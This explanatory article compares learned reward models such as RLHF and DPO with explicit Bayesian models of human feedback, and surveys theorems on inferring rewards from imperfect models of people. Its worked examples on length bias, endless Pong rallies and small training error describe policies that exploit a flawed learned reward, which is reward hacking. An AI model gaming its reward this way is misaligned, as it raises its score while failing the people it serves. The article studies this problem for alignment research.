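# Learned reward models and explicit models of human feedback: why they behave differently

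## Two ways to infer what people want from their feedback

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers its goal from human feedback, instead of taking the goal from a programmer's formula. The feedback may be a choice between two chatbot answers, a demonstration of a driving manoeuvre, a push that moves a robot arm aside, or a press of the off switch. Researchers turned to reward learning because many goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The goal would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function. A rough approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

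A reward is a function that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. For a robot, the outcome is usually a trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through and actions it takes. For a language model, it is a response to a prompt. A policy gives the probability that the system will take each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error until its expected reward is high. The reward is the only guide in that process, so errors in it cause the system to learn the wrong behaviour.

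There are two main ways to get from feedback to a reward. One is to show people pairs of outputs, record which they prefer, and train a neural network to predict those preferences. The network, called a learned reward model, gives each output a single score that serves as the reward. This is the usual method for chatbots.

The other way is for a researcher to write down an explicit observation model, which is a formula for the probability of each piece of feedback given what the person wants. The researcher then uses Bayes' theorem to infer what the person wants from the feedback. The result is normally a posterior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions that takes the feedback into account. Much of this work concerns robots and small simulated worlds.

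The two methods nearly always share one formula, even though they look very different when written out, so the formula can't be what makes them behave differently.

### The person as a noisy chooser

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give the most general version of the shared formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every piece of feedback as a person's approximately optimal choice from a set of options. To apply this, a researcher has to specify this choice set and a grounding function.

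The choice set contains the options the person is assumed to have been choosing among. For a comparison, these are the two outputs on the screen. For a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have demonstrated, which nobody can list. The grounding function, written ψ, maps each option to a trajectory, because only trajectories have rewards. In a comparison, the options are already trajectories. Pressing a robot's off switch can also be treated as a comparison between two trajectories, because the person could either press the switch or do nothing. Pressing it maps to the trajectory in which the robot carries on up to that moment and then stands still, and doing nothing maps to the trajectory the robot was about to complete.

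The probability that the person picks option c* from choice set C, given reward r, is then

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c^*)))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c)))}$$

Under this assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, the choice is random, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the best option. When β is negative, the person tends to pick the worse one.

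Psychologists and economists have long used this exponential formula, and Jeon and colleagues add a derivation. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. Many probability distributions fit that description. The Boltzmann distribution is the one with the highest entropy, meaning it builds in no further assumptions, and a larger average shortfall gives a smaller β. This is a decent reason to use the formula when nothing else is known about the person, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

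To learn from a choice, multiply the prior probability of each candidate reward by the probability of the choice under that reward, and rescale so that the results sum to one:

$$P(r \mid c^*) \propto P(c^* \mid r, C) \, P(r)$$

In the off-switch example, suppose that standing still is worth 0 and that the robot's current plan is equally likely under the prior to be worth +2 or −2 to the person. With β = 1, the person would press the switch 88% of the time if the plan is worth −2 and 12% of the time if it is worth +2, so a press raises the probability that the plan is bad from 50% to 88%. With β = 0.1, a press raises it only to 55%, because someone that erratic would press the switch 45% of the time even if the plan were good.

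An explicit model can combine different kinds of feedback in one calculation. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply, each with its own choice set and its own β. Jeon and colleagues tried this in simulated grid worlds with demonstrations and comparisons. Demonstrations were more informative at the start, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. Using both gave a more accurate final result than demonstrations alone and reached it faster than comparisons alone. However, the simulated person never made a mistake, which made the problem easier.

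The drawback is that each ingredient can be wrong. A driver might demonstrate a slow route because they have never heard of the fast one. If the assumed choice set includes the fast route, a robot learning from the demonstration will infer that the driver dislikes it. Jeon and colleagues warn about this risk when the choice set is unobserved. They also warn that a robot with a misspecified, or incorrect, model of the person may learn a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

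### The same formula inside a reward network

With only two options, A and B, the Boltzmann formula simplifies. Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential for A, and only the gap between the two rewards is left:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta \, [r(A) - r(B)])}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance that the person picks the better option. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives 99%. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle to predict the chance of a win from the difference in points.

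To train a reward model, an engineer collects comparisons and adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log P(winner ≻ loser), with β set to 1. A pair's loss is 0.13 if the network scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. Minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the probability of the observed choices under the Bradley–Terry model. A learned reward model is therefore a maximum-likelihood estimate under a Boltzmann model of the person, which is how Jeon and colleagues fit reward networks into their scheme. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same connection, identifying the loss as that of a binary logit, a standard model of choice in economics.

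A reward network assumes a model of how people choose, even if its developers never discuss one. Setting β to 1 does no harm when all the comparisons come from one source of constant reliability. Choices depend only on β times the reward gap, so the network can fit a more reliable person by learning bigger gaps.

Christiano and colleagues brought this method to modern deep reinforcement learning. Earlier systems had also learned from comparisons, but their rewards were simple functions of features a researcher had picked by hand. One of them, by Wilson and colleagues in 2012, used Bayesian inference, though its feedback came from a simulated person whose choices followed the system's own model. Christiano and colleagues dropped the hand-picked features and used feedback from real people, who watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. A network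 learned to predict their choices while a policy trained on the network's score.

With 700 comparisons, simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, and feedback from real people was usually only slightly less effective than feedback computed from the true reward. Results on Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. In the best-known result, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function. It learned from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

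In the same experiments, when the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the learned reward captured only part of the true reward, and the policies that maximised it could behave bizarrely. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on forever. As the policy changed, it reached out-of-distribution situations, meaning situations unlike the ones people had judged.

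The method has changed little since. In the standard version, described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads a prompt and a response, produces one number at the end, and is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The preference labels come from human annotators, from a language model with careful instructions, or from both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a second stage, which trains the policy to increase its expected score minus a penalty. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Many papers write this KL weight as β, which is confusing because it is unrelated to the β that describes how rational a person is.

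Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward network. It treats the policy's probabilities, relative to the starting model's, as an implicit reward. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the method still relies on the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so it makes the same assumptions about how people choose and has the same weaknesses. For instance, people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single score can reproduce that.

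### What can still differ

If the formula is the same, differences in behaviour could come from the range of rewards considered, whether the output is one best guess or a full distribution, how closely the model of the person fits actual people, or whether learning is separate from acting. In practice these four factors tend to occur together, but a researcher can change any one without changing the others.

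A neural network can represent an enormous variety of reward functions, including many that depend on things no one had in mind. Explicit models have mostly used short lists of features. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), for example, every candidate reward is a weighted sum of given features. A short list can exclude spurious features, the properties that go with the preferred option in the training data but are not what the person values. It can also leave out something the person does value, if whoever wrote the list forgot it. Reward networks are similar in that their last step is also a weighted sum of features, 8,192 of them in one large model, LLaMA 70B, according to Liu and colleagues. But training shapes these features, whereas a person chooses the ones in an explicit model.

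A trained network also normally supplies a point estimate, a single best-fitting reward with no record of the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this loses important information, because behaviour rarely identifies a single reward. In their example, an expert keeps returning to a state from which the next step leads at random to one of three places, and any of the three could be the expert's goal. They therefore combined a prior with a Boltzmann likelihood and computed the whole posterior distribution over rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same ingredients, then uses the posterior to find policies that hold up in bad cases and to decide where the expert's next demonstration should start.

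Ramachandran and Amir also proved that if a system must commit to one policy and will learn nothing further, the best policy in expectation is the one that is optimal for the average reward under the posterior. This is because a fixed policy's total expected reward is a linear function of the rewards of the individual states, so averaging over many possible reward functions gives the same answer as using the average reward function once. A system that computes a posterior and then plans on its mean is therefore using a point estimate again. The width of the distribution affects behaviour only if the system is cautious, can ask questions, or can otherwise find out more.

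Reward networks can also estimate uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks on different samples of the data, used their average as the reward, and asked people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. They called this way of choosing clips a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

The model of the person can also vary. Standard training assumes the same reliability, β, for every rater and every question. From the start, Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate however obvious the answer is. With this change, the predicted probability never rises above 95%. Liu and colleagues survey versions in which β differs between raters or depends on the kind of question. Without such adjustments, training averages out differences between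 people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that pooling many people's comparisons produces one score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the data, rather than a neutral human preference. Even a tailored model has limits, since there are proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's wants from their biases.

Finally, a system can learn the reward separately from learning how to act, or it can combine the two. Christiano and colleagues present it as a feature of their approach that one process learns the goal and another learns the behaviour. The policy is then trained to maximise the current score and gains nothing by finding out more about the goal. In an assistance game, the person and the machine share a reward that only the person knows. The machine has to infer this reward while acting, so asking or waiting can be worth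 the delay. Using an explicit observation model doesn't automatically give the machine this reason to ask or wait. In *Inverse Reward Design*, the robot infers the reward first and plans afterwards, just as a chatbot developer trains the reward model before the policy.

### Quality and length: a worked example

A toy case shows how much each of these differences matters. Suppose every response has a quality x and a length z, both on scales where 0 is average, and the person's true reward is a weighted sum, $w_x x + w_z z$. Suppose also that x = z for every response in the training data, so better responses are always longer.

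Raters compare responses according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 and pick a response with x = z = 1 over one with x = z = 0 in 88% of cases. With ample data, that frequency fixes the reward gap at 2, so $w_x + w_z = 2$, but it does not determine how the total is split between the two weights. A person who cares only about quality (weights 2 and 0), one who cares only about length (0 and 2), and one who likes quality and hates length (5 and −3) would all produce the same data. The true reward is therefore not identifiable, even with unlimited feedback of this kind. Liu and colleagues show the general rule that comparisons provide information only about directions in the weights that change reward differences.

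A new response has x = −1 and z = 3, so it is bad but very long. It is the first response whose length does not match its quality.

Gradient descent finds the point estimate by starting both weights at zero and moving them at each step in proportion to the feature differences between the two responses. The two features always differ by the same amount, so the weights stay equal and both end at 1. The new response scores −1 + 3 = 2. An ordinary good response with x = z = 1 also scores 2, so the output doesn't distinguish the two.

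For the posterior, start with a standard normal prior on each weight. After the data, the weights are $1 + d$ and $1 - d$, where d is normal with mean 0 and variance ½. The score of the new response is

$$-(1 + d) + 3(1 - d) = 2 - 4d$$

The mean is still 2, but the standard deviation is 4 × √½ ≈ 2.83, so there is a 24% chance that the true score is negative. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that better data would remove it. A handful of comparisons between short good responses and long bad ones would start to shrink it. For the ordinary response, the d terms cancel and the score is 2 with no uncertainty.

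Whether the posterior helps depends on how the system uses it to choose a response. If the bad response is a little longer, with z = 3.2, its mean score rises to 2.2, and a system that maximises expected reward now prefers it to the ordinary response, even with a posterior. A system that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean, similar to the cautious objectives Liu and colleagues describe, gives the bad response −0.77 and chooses the ordinary response, which scores 2. If the person cares only about quality, the bad response is worth −2, and choosing it is a small case of reward hacking, because the learned reward goes up while the true reward goes down.

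All of this assumes that the model includes both features. An explicit model can also leave one out, as the table shows.

| Method | Weights (quality, length) | Score when x = −1, z = 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | 1, 1 | 2 | not recorded |
| Posterior, standard normal priors | 1, 1 on average | 2 | 2.83 |
| Posterior, narrow prior on length | 1.98, 0.02 on average | −1.92 | 0.40 |
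| Explicit model without length | 2, none | −2 | 0 |
| Explicit model without quality | none, 2 | 6 | 0 |

If the researcher has no measure of quality and leaves it out, the only length weight that fits the data is 2, and the model gives the new response a score of 6 with no uncertainty. For someone who cares about quality, this is less accurate than the plain network's answer, even though the method is fully Bayesian and its posterior is exact. Leaving out length instead gives −2, which is correct for that person. Both models fit the training data perfectly, so the correct answer came from something the researcher knew before seeing any data.

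That knowledge doesn't have to be certain to help. The narrow prior in the table has a standard deviation of 0.1 for the length weight, which means that length probably matters little, and it gives −1.92, most of the way to −2. Ordinary training can use the same knowledge. A slight penalty on large weights, 100 times stronger for length than for quality, would give essentially the same result.

The closest published parallel is an experiment in *Inverse Reward Design*. The feedback is a reward function that a designer wrote for some training environments, and the method treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. In one simulated world, two sensors agree about the terrain throughout training. In the test, lava gives the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive onto the lava. The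 posterior contains reward functions that rely on either sensor, and a robot that plans for the worst case among them heads for a target on which both sensors agree.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot this cautious would also steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold. A posterior also protects only against the alternatives it contains, so the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. They note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what the designer wanted.

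## What can be proved about inferring rewards with an imperfect model of the person

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a person's reward from their behaviour. Every method needs an assumption about how wants turn into actions. The quality-and-length example assumed that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but real people don't, and nobody expects to write down a perfect model of a person. Theorists have therefore asked what guarantees are possible when the model is missing or wrong. Their answers range from no guarantee to an error bound that shrinks as the model improves. The answers differ mostly because the theorems allow different rewards and measure error differently.

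### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, so it includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the policy. To give the observer the best chance, they assume it knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

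For every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. A complete record of someone's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward.

A more sensible planner causes the same problem. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives exactly the same policy as p applied to R. If p is a perfect maximiser, the two descriptions are "maximises R" and "minimises −R", and they agree on every action in every environment. Someone who always takes the last slice of cake may like cake and be good at getting what they like, or may hate cake and consistently fail to avoid it. No experiment on the person's behaviour would show which is true, whereas a few well-chosen comparisons would have settled the question in the quality-and-length example.

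Not knowing the reward can lead to high regret, which is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy available. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues. By this theorem, if a system knows nothing about the reward, then for any policy it follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

Machine learning usually handles this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether that works here, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so the planner and reward together can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd explanations come very close to that minimum, because they need only the policy π and a few lines of code.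 One is a planner that always outputs π, paired with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

An explanation that people would find reasonable needs a longer program. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner has to include the size of that bias and of hundreds of others. Preferring simplicity therefore favors the absurd explanations. It also does not distinguish a reasonable explanation from its negation, because two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program.

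The paper proves its results on the absurd explanations and on negation, assuming a programming language in which operations like negation are short. It only conjectures that the reasonable explanation is much longer, based on how much people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. But the negation result is enough to show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem.

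Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system inferring a person's rewards needs normative assumptions that it can't get from observation alone. These are assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as a mistake. People must already share some of them, since they constantly judge what others want and often agree.

Both approaches make such an assumption when they take β to be positive, which rules out the possibility that the person is minimising −R. The assumption is reasonable because most people mostly choose what they prefer, and it applies equally to reward networks and explicit models. The theorem is mainly a problem for the more ambitious plan of learning a person's wants and biases together from behaviour, without assuming anything about either.

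Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, had made a related argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the easy problem, the system has unlimited computing power and complete data on how people behave. The problem is still hard because the system has to find a better policy than the one it learned from. A system can imitate a weak chess player by predicting the player's moves, without deciding which were mistakes. But to help the player win, it has to treat the losing moves as errors rather than as a wish to lose, and it can't tell which they are from the moves alone.

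*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining several people's feedback does not determine whether a reward or its negative is correct. They train one reward network on comparisons from many annotators and give each annotator their own rationality coefficient, which may be negative. Only the product of that coefficient and the reward gap affects the choice probabilities, so reversing the sign of the reward and of every coefficient leaves the probability of all the data unchanged. They prove that if the comparisons connect all the outputs and the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the data determine everything except a constant added to the reward, a common scale and that sign. Fixing the largest coefficient at size 1 removes the scale ambiguity, but the sign remains unknown, so one can tell which annotators agree with each other but not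 which group is right.

The way training starts determines which group of annotators the method follows. The reward network initially gives every output a score of zero and all annotators get equal trust, so the first update follows the larger group. With three reliable simulated annotators and one who systematically gave the opposite answer, the method learned a reward with the right sign in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three opposed, it learned the wrong sign in all 200. When the network instead started from large random scores, it got the right sign in 36% of runs in the first case and 62.5% in the second. Across every possible mix of ten annotators, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered opposed ones. The sign therefore depends on the assumption that most annotators are reliable, which enters through the network's initial weights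 and does not appear in the loss function.

### Which mistakes the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how wrong a designer's model of a person can be when data is unlimited. The person has a true reward R* and behaves according to some process g, but the designer assumes a different process f, so the system learns a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under f. The mistake is tolerable if the learned reward is always equivalent to R*. Two rewards are equivalent under the paper's looser standard if they have the same best policies, and under its stricter standard if they put all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters whenever a system can't reach the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

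Here the person chooses single actions, so the Boltzmann formula uses each action's value in place of its reward. The value is the total reward expected from taking the action and then acting optimally. Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, because that changes only the scale of the learned reward, which doesn't affect the order of policies.

Under the looser standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates far more kinds of behaviour. The person need only take every action sometimes and the best one most often. Suppose someone picks option A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, and picks C more often than B only because C is heavily advertised. The learned reward wrongly ranks C above B but correctly ranks A first.

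Some early methods instead assumed that people always act optimally. That model tolerates no misspecification under either standard. Even when it is correct, it can't recover the order of all policies, because someone who always picks the best option gives no information about how the others compare. Noisy choices help show how they compare, provided the model accounts for the noise.

Both reward networks and explicit models get this advantage from the Boltzmann formula. However, many human biases break the condition. A procrastinator who cares about a task may still put it off on most days, so the most frequent action is not the best one.

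Most models of sequential behaviour include a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes a reward worth less with each step of delay, and the dynamics, meaning the probability that each action leads to each next state. Skalse and Abate prove that if either is wrong, almost no natural model of behaviour can guarantee even that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward.

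The reason is that some changes to a reward have no effect on behaviour. Pick any function Φ of the state and add this bonus to each step from state s to state s′:

$$\gamma \, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole trajectory, the bonuses cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, so they don't change the person's behaviour. This is called potential shaping. Suppose the designer assumes γ = 0.90, and the learned reward includes such a bonus with Φ = 1,000 for being in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. At that value of γ, the bonus is harmless. If the right value is 0.91, the terms no longer cancel, and each arrival in the kitchen carries a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If the rewards the person cares about are around 1, a robot planning with 0.91 will give up almost any of those rewards to avoid the kitchen.

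Errors in the dynamics work the same way. Suppose the designer believes an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both states then has the same expected value as rewards of 101 and −99, so the designer can't tell them apart from behaviour. If the first state actually comes up 51% of the time, the expected value of the second pair of rewards is 3 instead of 1.

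*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor or nearly correct dynamics doesn't guarantee a learned reward that puts policies in a similar order to the true one, though Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would. The paper measures the distance between two rewards after removing differences that don't affect behaviour and rescaling both to the same size. The distance is 0 when the rewards put all policies in the same order, 1 when they are exact opposites, and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the learned reward can be about 0.5 from the true one.

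These are worst cases, and preferring small rewards may be a defence against them. A method that did so would never choose the kitchen example's bonus of 1,000, which isn't needed to fit the data. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward stays in the set. Their 2023 paper gives an extreme case, in which only one kind of step has any reward and a wrong discount factor does no harm. A short list of features can therefore protect an explicit model independently of its posterior.

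The discount and dynamics theorems also matter less for chatbots, because they concern people who plan over many steps. A rater who compares two finished answers isn't planning, and a reward model that gives each answer one score needs neither a discount factor nor dynamics. This advantage comes from the type of feedback, so an explicit model of the same comparisons would have it too.

Another result from 2024 affects every method. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee that the inferred reward is good if the observed policy is even slightly wrong. Someone who picks A over B 50.1% of the time seems to prefer A, and someone who picks A 49.9% of the time seems to prefer B, so an error of 0.2 percentage points reverses the conclusion. This mistake can be serious even when the choices are almost evenly split, because we can infer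 only β times the reward gap from them. A gap of 0.004 with β = 1 gives 50.1%, but so does a gap of 4 with β = 0.001, which describes someone who cares a lot but chooses badly.

### When a better model of the person gives a better reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, but first proves a negative result. The paper describes the reward by a parameter vector θ and fits it by maximum likelihood. The negative result, Theorem 2, covers problems with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model and whose most likely actions are the observed ones, yet the squared error in θ exceeds half of its largest possible value.

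Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses one number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 1 want high numbers and people with θ near 0 want low ones. If the observed choice is 0.99, the assumed model implies a θ near 1. But people with θ below 0.001 might also have a strange fixation on a tiny interval around 0.99, which makes them a billion times more likely to choose numbers there than the assumed model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, the fixation barely changes their overall behaviour, yet a choice of 0.99 would now be strong evidence for a θ near 0. The example works only because the fixation is centred on the observed choice, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

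To rule out such quirks, they assume strong log-concavity. This means that the log-probability of each action, plotted against θ, is always a hill with curvature of at least some c > 0. Roughly, making chocolate even more rewarding for a chocolate lover never turns them towards vanilla. Theorem 3 then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c} \, D$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameter vector, $\theta^*$ is the true one, and D is the average KL divergence between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions, over the situations the person encounters. If D halves, the bound on the squared error halves too. Improving the model of the person therefore pays off steadily.

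How useful this bound is depends on c. For a Bradley–Terry choice between two options whose reward gap is the unknown parameter, the curvature is the probability of picking the better option times the probability of picking the worse one. This is about 0.105 for a gap of 2 and 0.0066 for a gap of 5. Allowing gaps of up to 5 instead of 2 makes the bound 16 times looser, because near-certain choices give little information about the size of the gap. In the quality-and-length example, shifting weight from quality to length changes no probability, so the curvature in that direction is zero, c is 0 and there is no bound. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption.

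The researchers tested this relationship in three small gridworlds. An agent had to reach a goal worth an unknown amount while avoiding lava, or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1, and each move had a 30% chance of going astray. The simulated people either underestimated that risk or were short-sighted, represented by too low a discount factor. The inferred value of the goal became gradually less accurate as the people's behaviour moved away from the assumed model. Accuracy also declined gradually in Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, when simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly.

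For a test on real behaviour, Hong and colleagues collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network on all the flights and treated it as the true human policy. They then inferred the location of the landing pad, using a model of the person that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The error in the inferred location fell as the human policy's share of the mixture rose.

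This is encouraging but limited. In each environment, the unknown reward was a single number, which left little room for a different reward to fit the same behaviour. One averaged imitation represented all ten people. The assumed model also improved by moving straight towards the true one, whereas a psychologist improving a model usually fixes one bias and leaves others in place.

Hong and colleagues also show that the error caused by a wrong discount factor is at most proportional to the mistake in the factor. This is compatible with the theorem that no such mistake is safe, because the two results concern different situations.

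| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards considered | Sets in which a single parameter value fits the data best | All rewards, including ones that behaviour can't distinguish |
| Error in the reward | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how the rewards order policies |
| Slightly wrong discount factor | Bounded error, under log-concavity | No useful guarantee |

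The kitchen bonus shows why the first row matters. It is one of infinitely many rewards that fit the same behaviour, and assuming a unique best fit rules out all but one of them. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption. They also criticise using the distance between parameters to compare rewards. Doubling a reward moves it a long way by this measure without changing what anyone should do. A reward of 0.01 for tea and 0 for coffee is close to a reward of 0 for tea and 0.01 for coffee, but the best choice is tea under the first and coffee under the second.

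The bound can also be very loose. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the formula in Hong and colleagues shows only that D is at most 11.1. Someone who always takes the same action has a KL divergence of only 1.6 from a model that picks among five actions at random. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula that small errors in the discount factor often do little harm.

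### Growing confident in the wrong reward

Even a full posterior over rewards, which this theory allows in place of a point estimate, can fail to show when the inferred reward is unreliable. Steinhardt and Evans explained why in a 2017 essay. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives her a reward of −1, finishing earns her an unknown reward, and finishing early is slightly better. She cares about the task but procrastinates until the last day.

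One explicit model assumes that Alice is optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. An optimal person would do the task on the first day or never, so each day of waiting counts as evidence that she doesn't care. After six days, the model assigns very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. Then she finishes it on the last day. Under this model, the whole sequence is plausible only if Alice is extremely erratic, so after all nine days the estimate of the reward is almost back where it started. A second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a bias that gives immediate costs and benefits extra weight. This model never assigns high probability to Alice not caring.

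The false confidence comes from repeated multiplication. Suppose a model predicts that someone who cares waits on 30% of days and someone who doesn't care waits on 80%. Each day of waiting multiplies the odds of not caring by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. After six days of waiting, even odds become about 360 to 1. If people who care actually wait on 80% of days too, the odds should have stayed even.

In general, as data accumulate, a posterior concentrates on the rewards whose predictions are closest to the person's actual behaviour in KL divergence. If the likelihood is wrong, these needn't include the true reward. Maximum likelihood converges on the same rewards, so with enough data it makes the same mistake as the posterior, which also puts nearly all its probability on the mistaken answer. The posterior's width measures how much uncertainty the data leave if the model of the person is right.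 In the quality-and-length example, the posterior stayed wide because the likelihood was correct and the data were uninformative. With Alice, the likelihood is wrong, so the inference only gets worse as more data arrive, until the last day.

Checking how well a model predicts behaviour may not expose the error either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few wrong details about the plan could easily predict fewer days correctly.

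The remedy in the Alice example was to include uncertainty about the person in the posterior, alongside uncertainty about the reward. Explicit models have an advantage here because they have an obvious place to add a new bias. But someone has to think of the bias first. Procrastination is well known, but nobody has a complete list of the ways people act against their own wants.

### People who are still finding out what they like

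The models so far treat a person's behaviour as fixed, apart from noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still learning what they like, such as a viewer who tries many film genres before finding that they love thrillers. The viewer finds out how rewarding each choice was, but the system sees only the choices, and what it can infer from them depends on how the viewer learns.

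Suppose the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks to zero over time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a system that assumes the person's latest choice is the best one has a total loss at most 1 more than theirs. But the system can't learn how much better that choice is, or how the others compare. The proof uses someone who picks the same option every time. They might value only that option or like all the options equally, and they behave without regret either way. Their choices are the same in both cases, so whatever the system guesses about the rewards, its total error grows in proportion to time in at least one of them.

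The other possibility is a learner whose choices follow the Boltzmann model according to their current beliefs, while those beliefs approach the truth. The system can then estimate rewards from the logarithms of how often the person picks each option. If a viewer has chosen thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and β is 1, the estimated rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96, on a scale where they add up to zero. Early exploration distorts these estimates, but its share of the data shrinks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the total error in the learner's beliefs grows only with the square root of time, the main part of the system's total error does too, and the average error falls towards zero.

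The guarantee holds only once the person has tried every option, and it is weaker when some options are rarely chosen. The calculation uses β, but a wrong value would only scale all the estimates by the same factor. A similar guarantee for matching the learner's choice probabilities has only been conjectured. The contrast between the two learners fits what Skalse and Abate found about optimal behaviour. A system can learn about second-best options only if people sometimes choose them and its model of those people correctly accounts for why.

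A chatbot that adapts to its user faces this problem whenever the user is new to a task. Learning only the best action may not be enough for such a system because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, this doesn't ensure good behaviour in another environment, where that action may be unavailable or have different effects.

### Small training error, large regret

Learned reward models face another gap, between how they are tested and how they are used, that would remain even if every rater followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on responses like those in the training data, but the policy moves towards the responses that score highest, including ones that were rare or absent in that data.

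Suppose one bad response makes up 1 in 10,000 training responses. Its true reward is −10, but the reward model gives it +10. All other responses have a true reward of 0, and the model scores them correctly. The average error is only 20/10,000 = 0.002, and a test set of 5,000 comparisons (10,000 responses) would contain the bad response about once. A policy that maximises the score produces the bad response every time, so its regret is 10.

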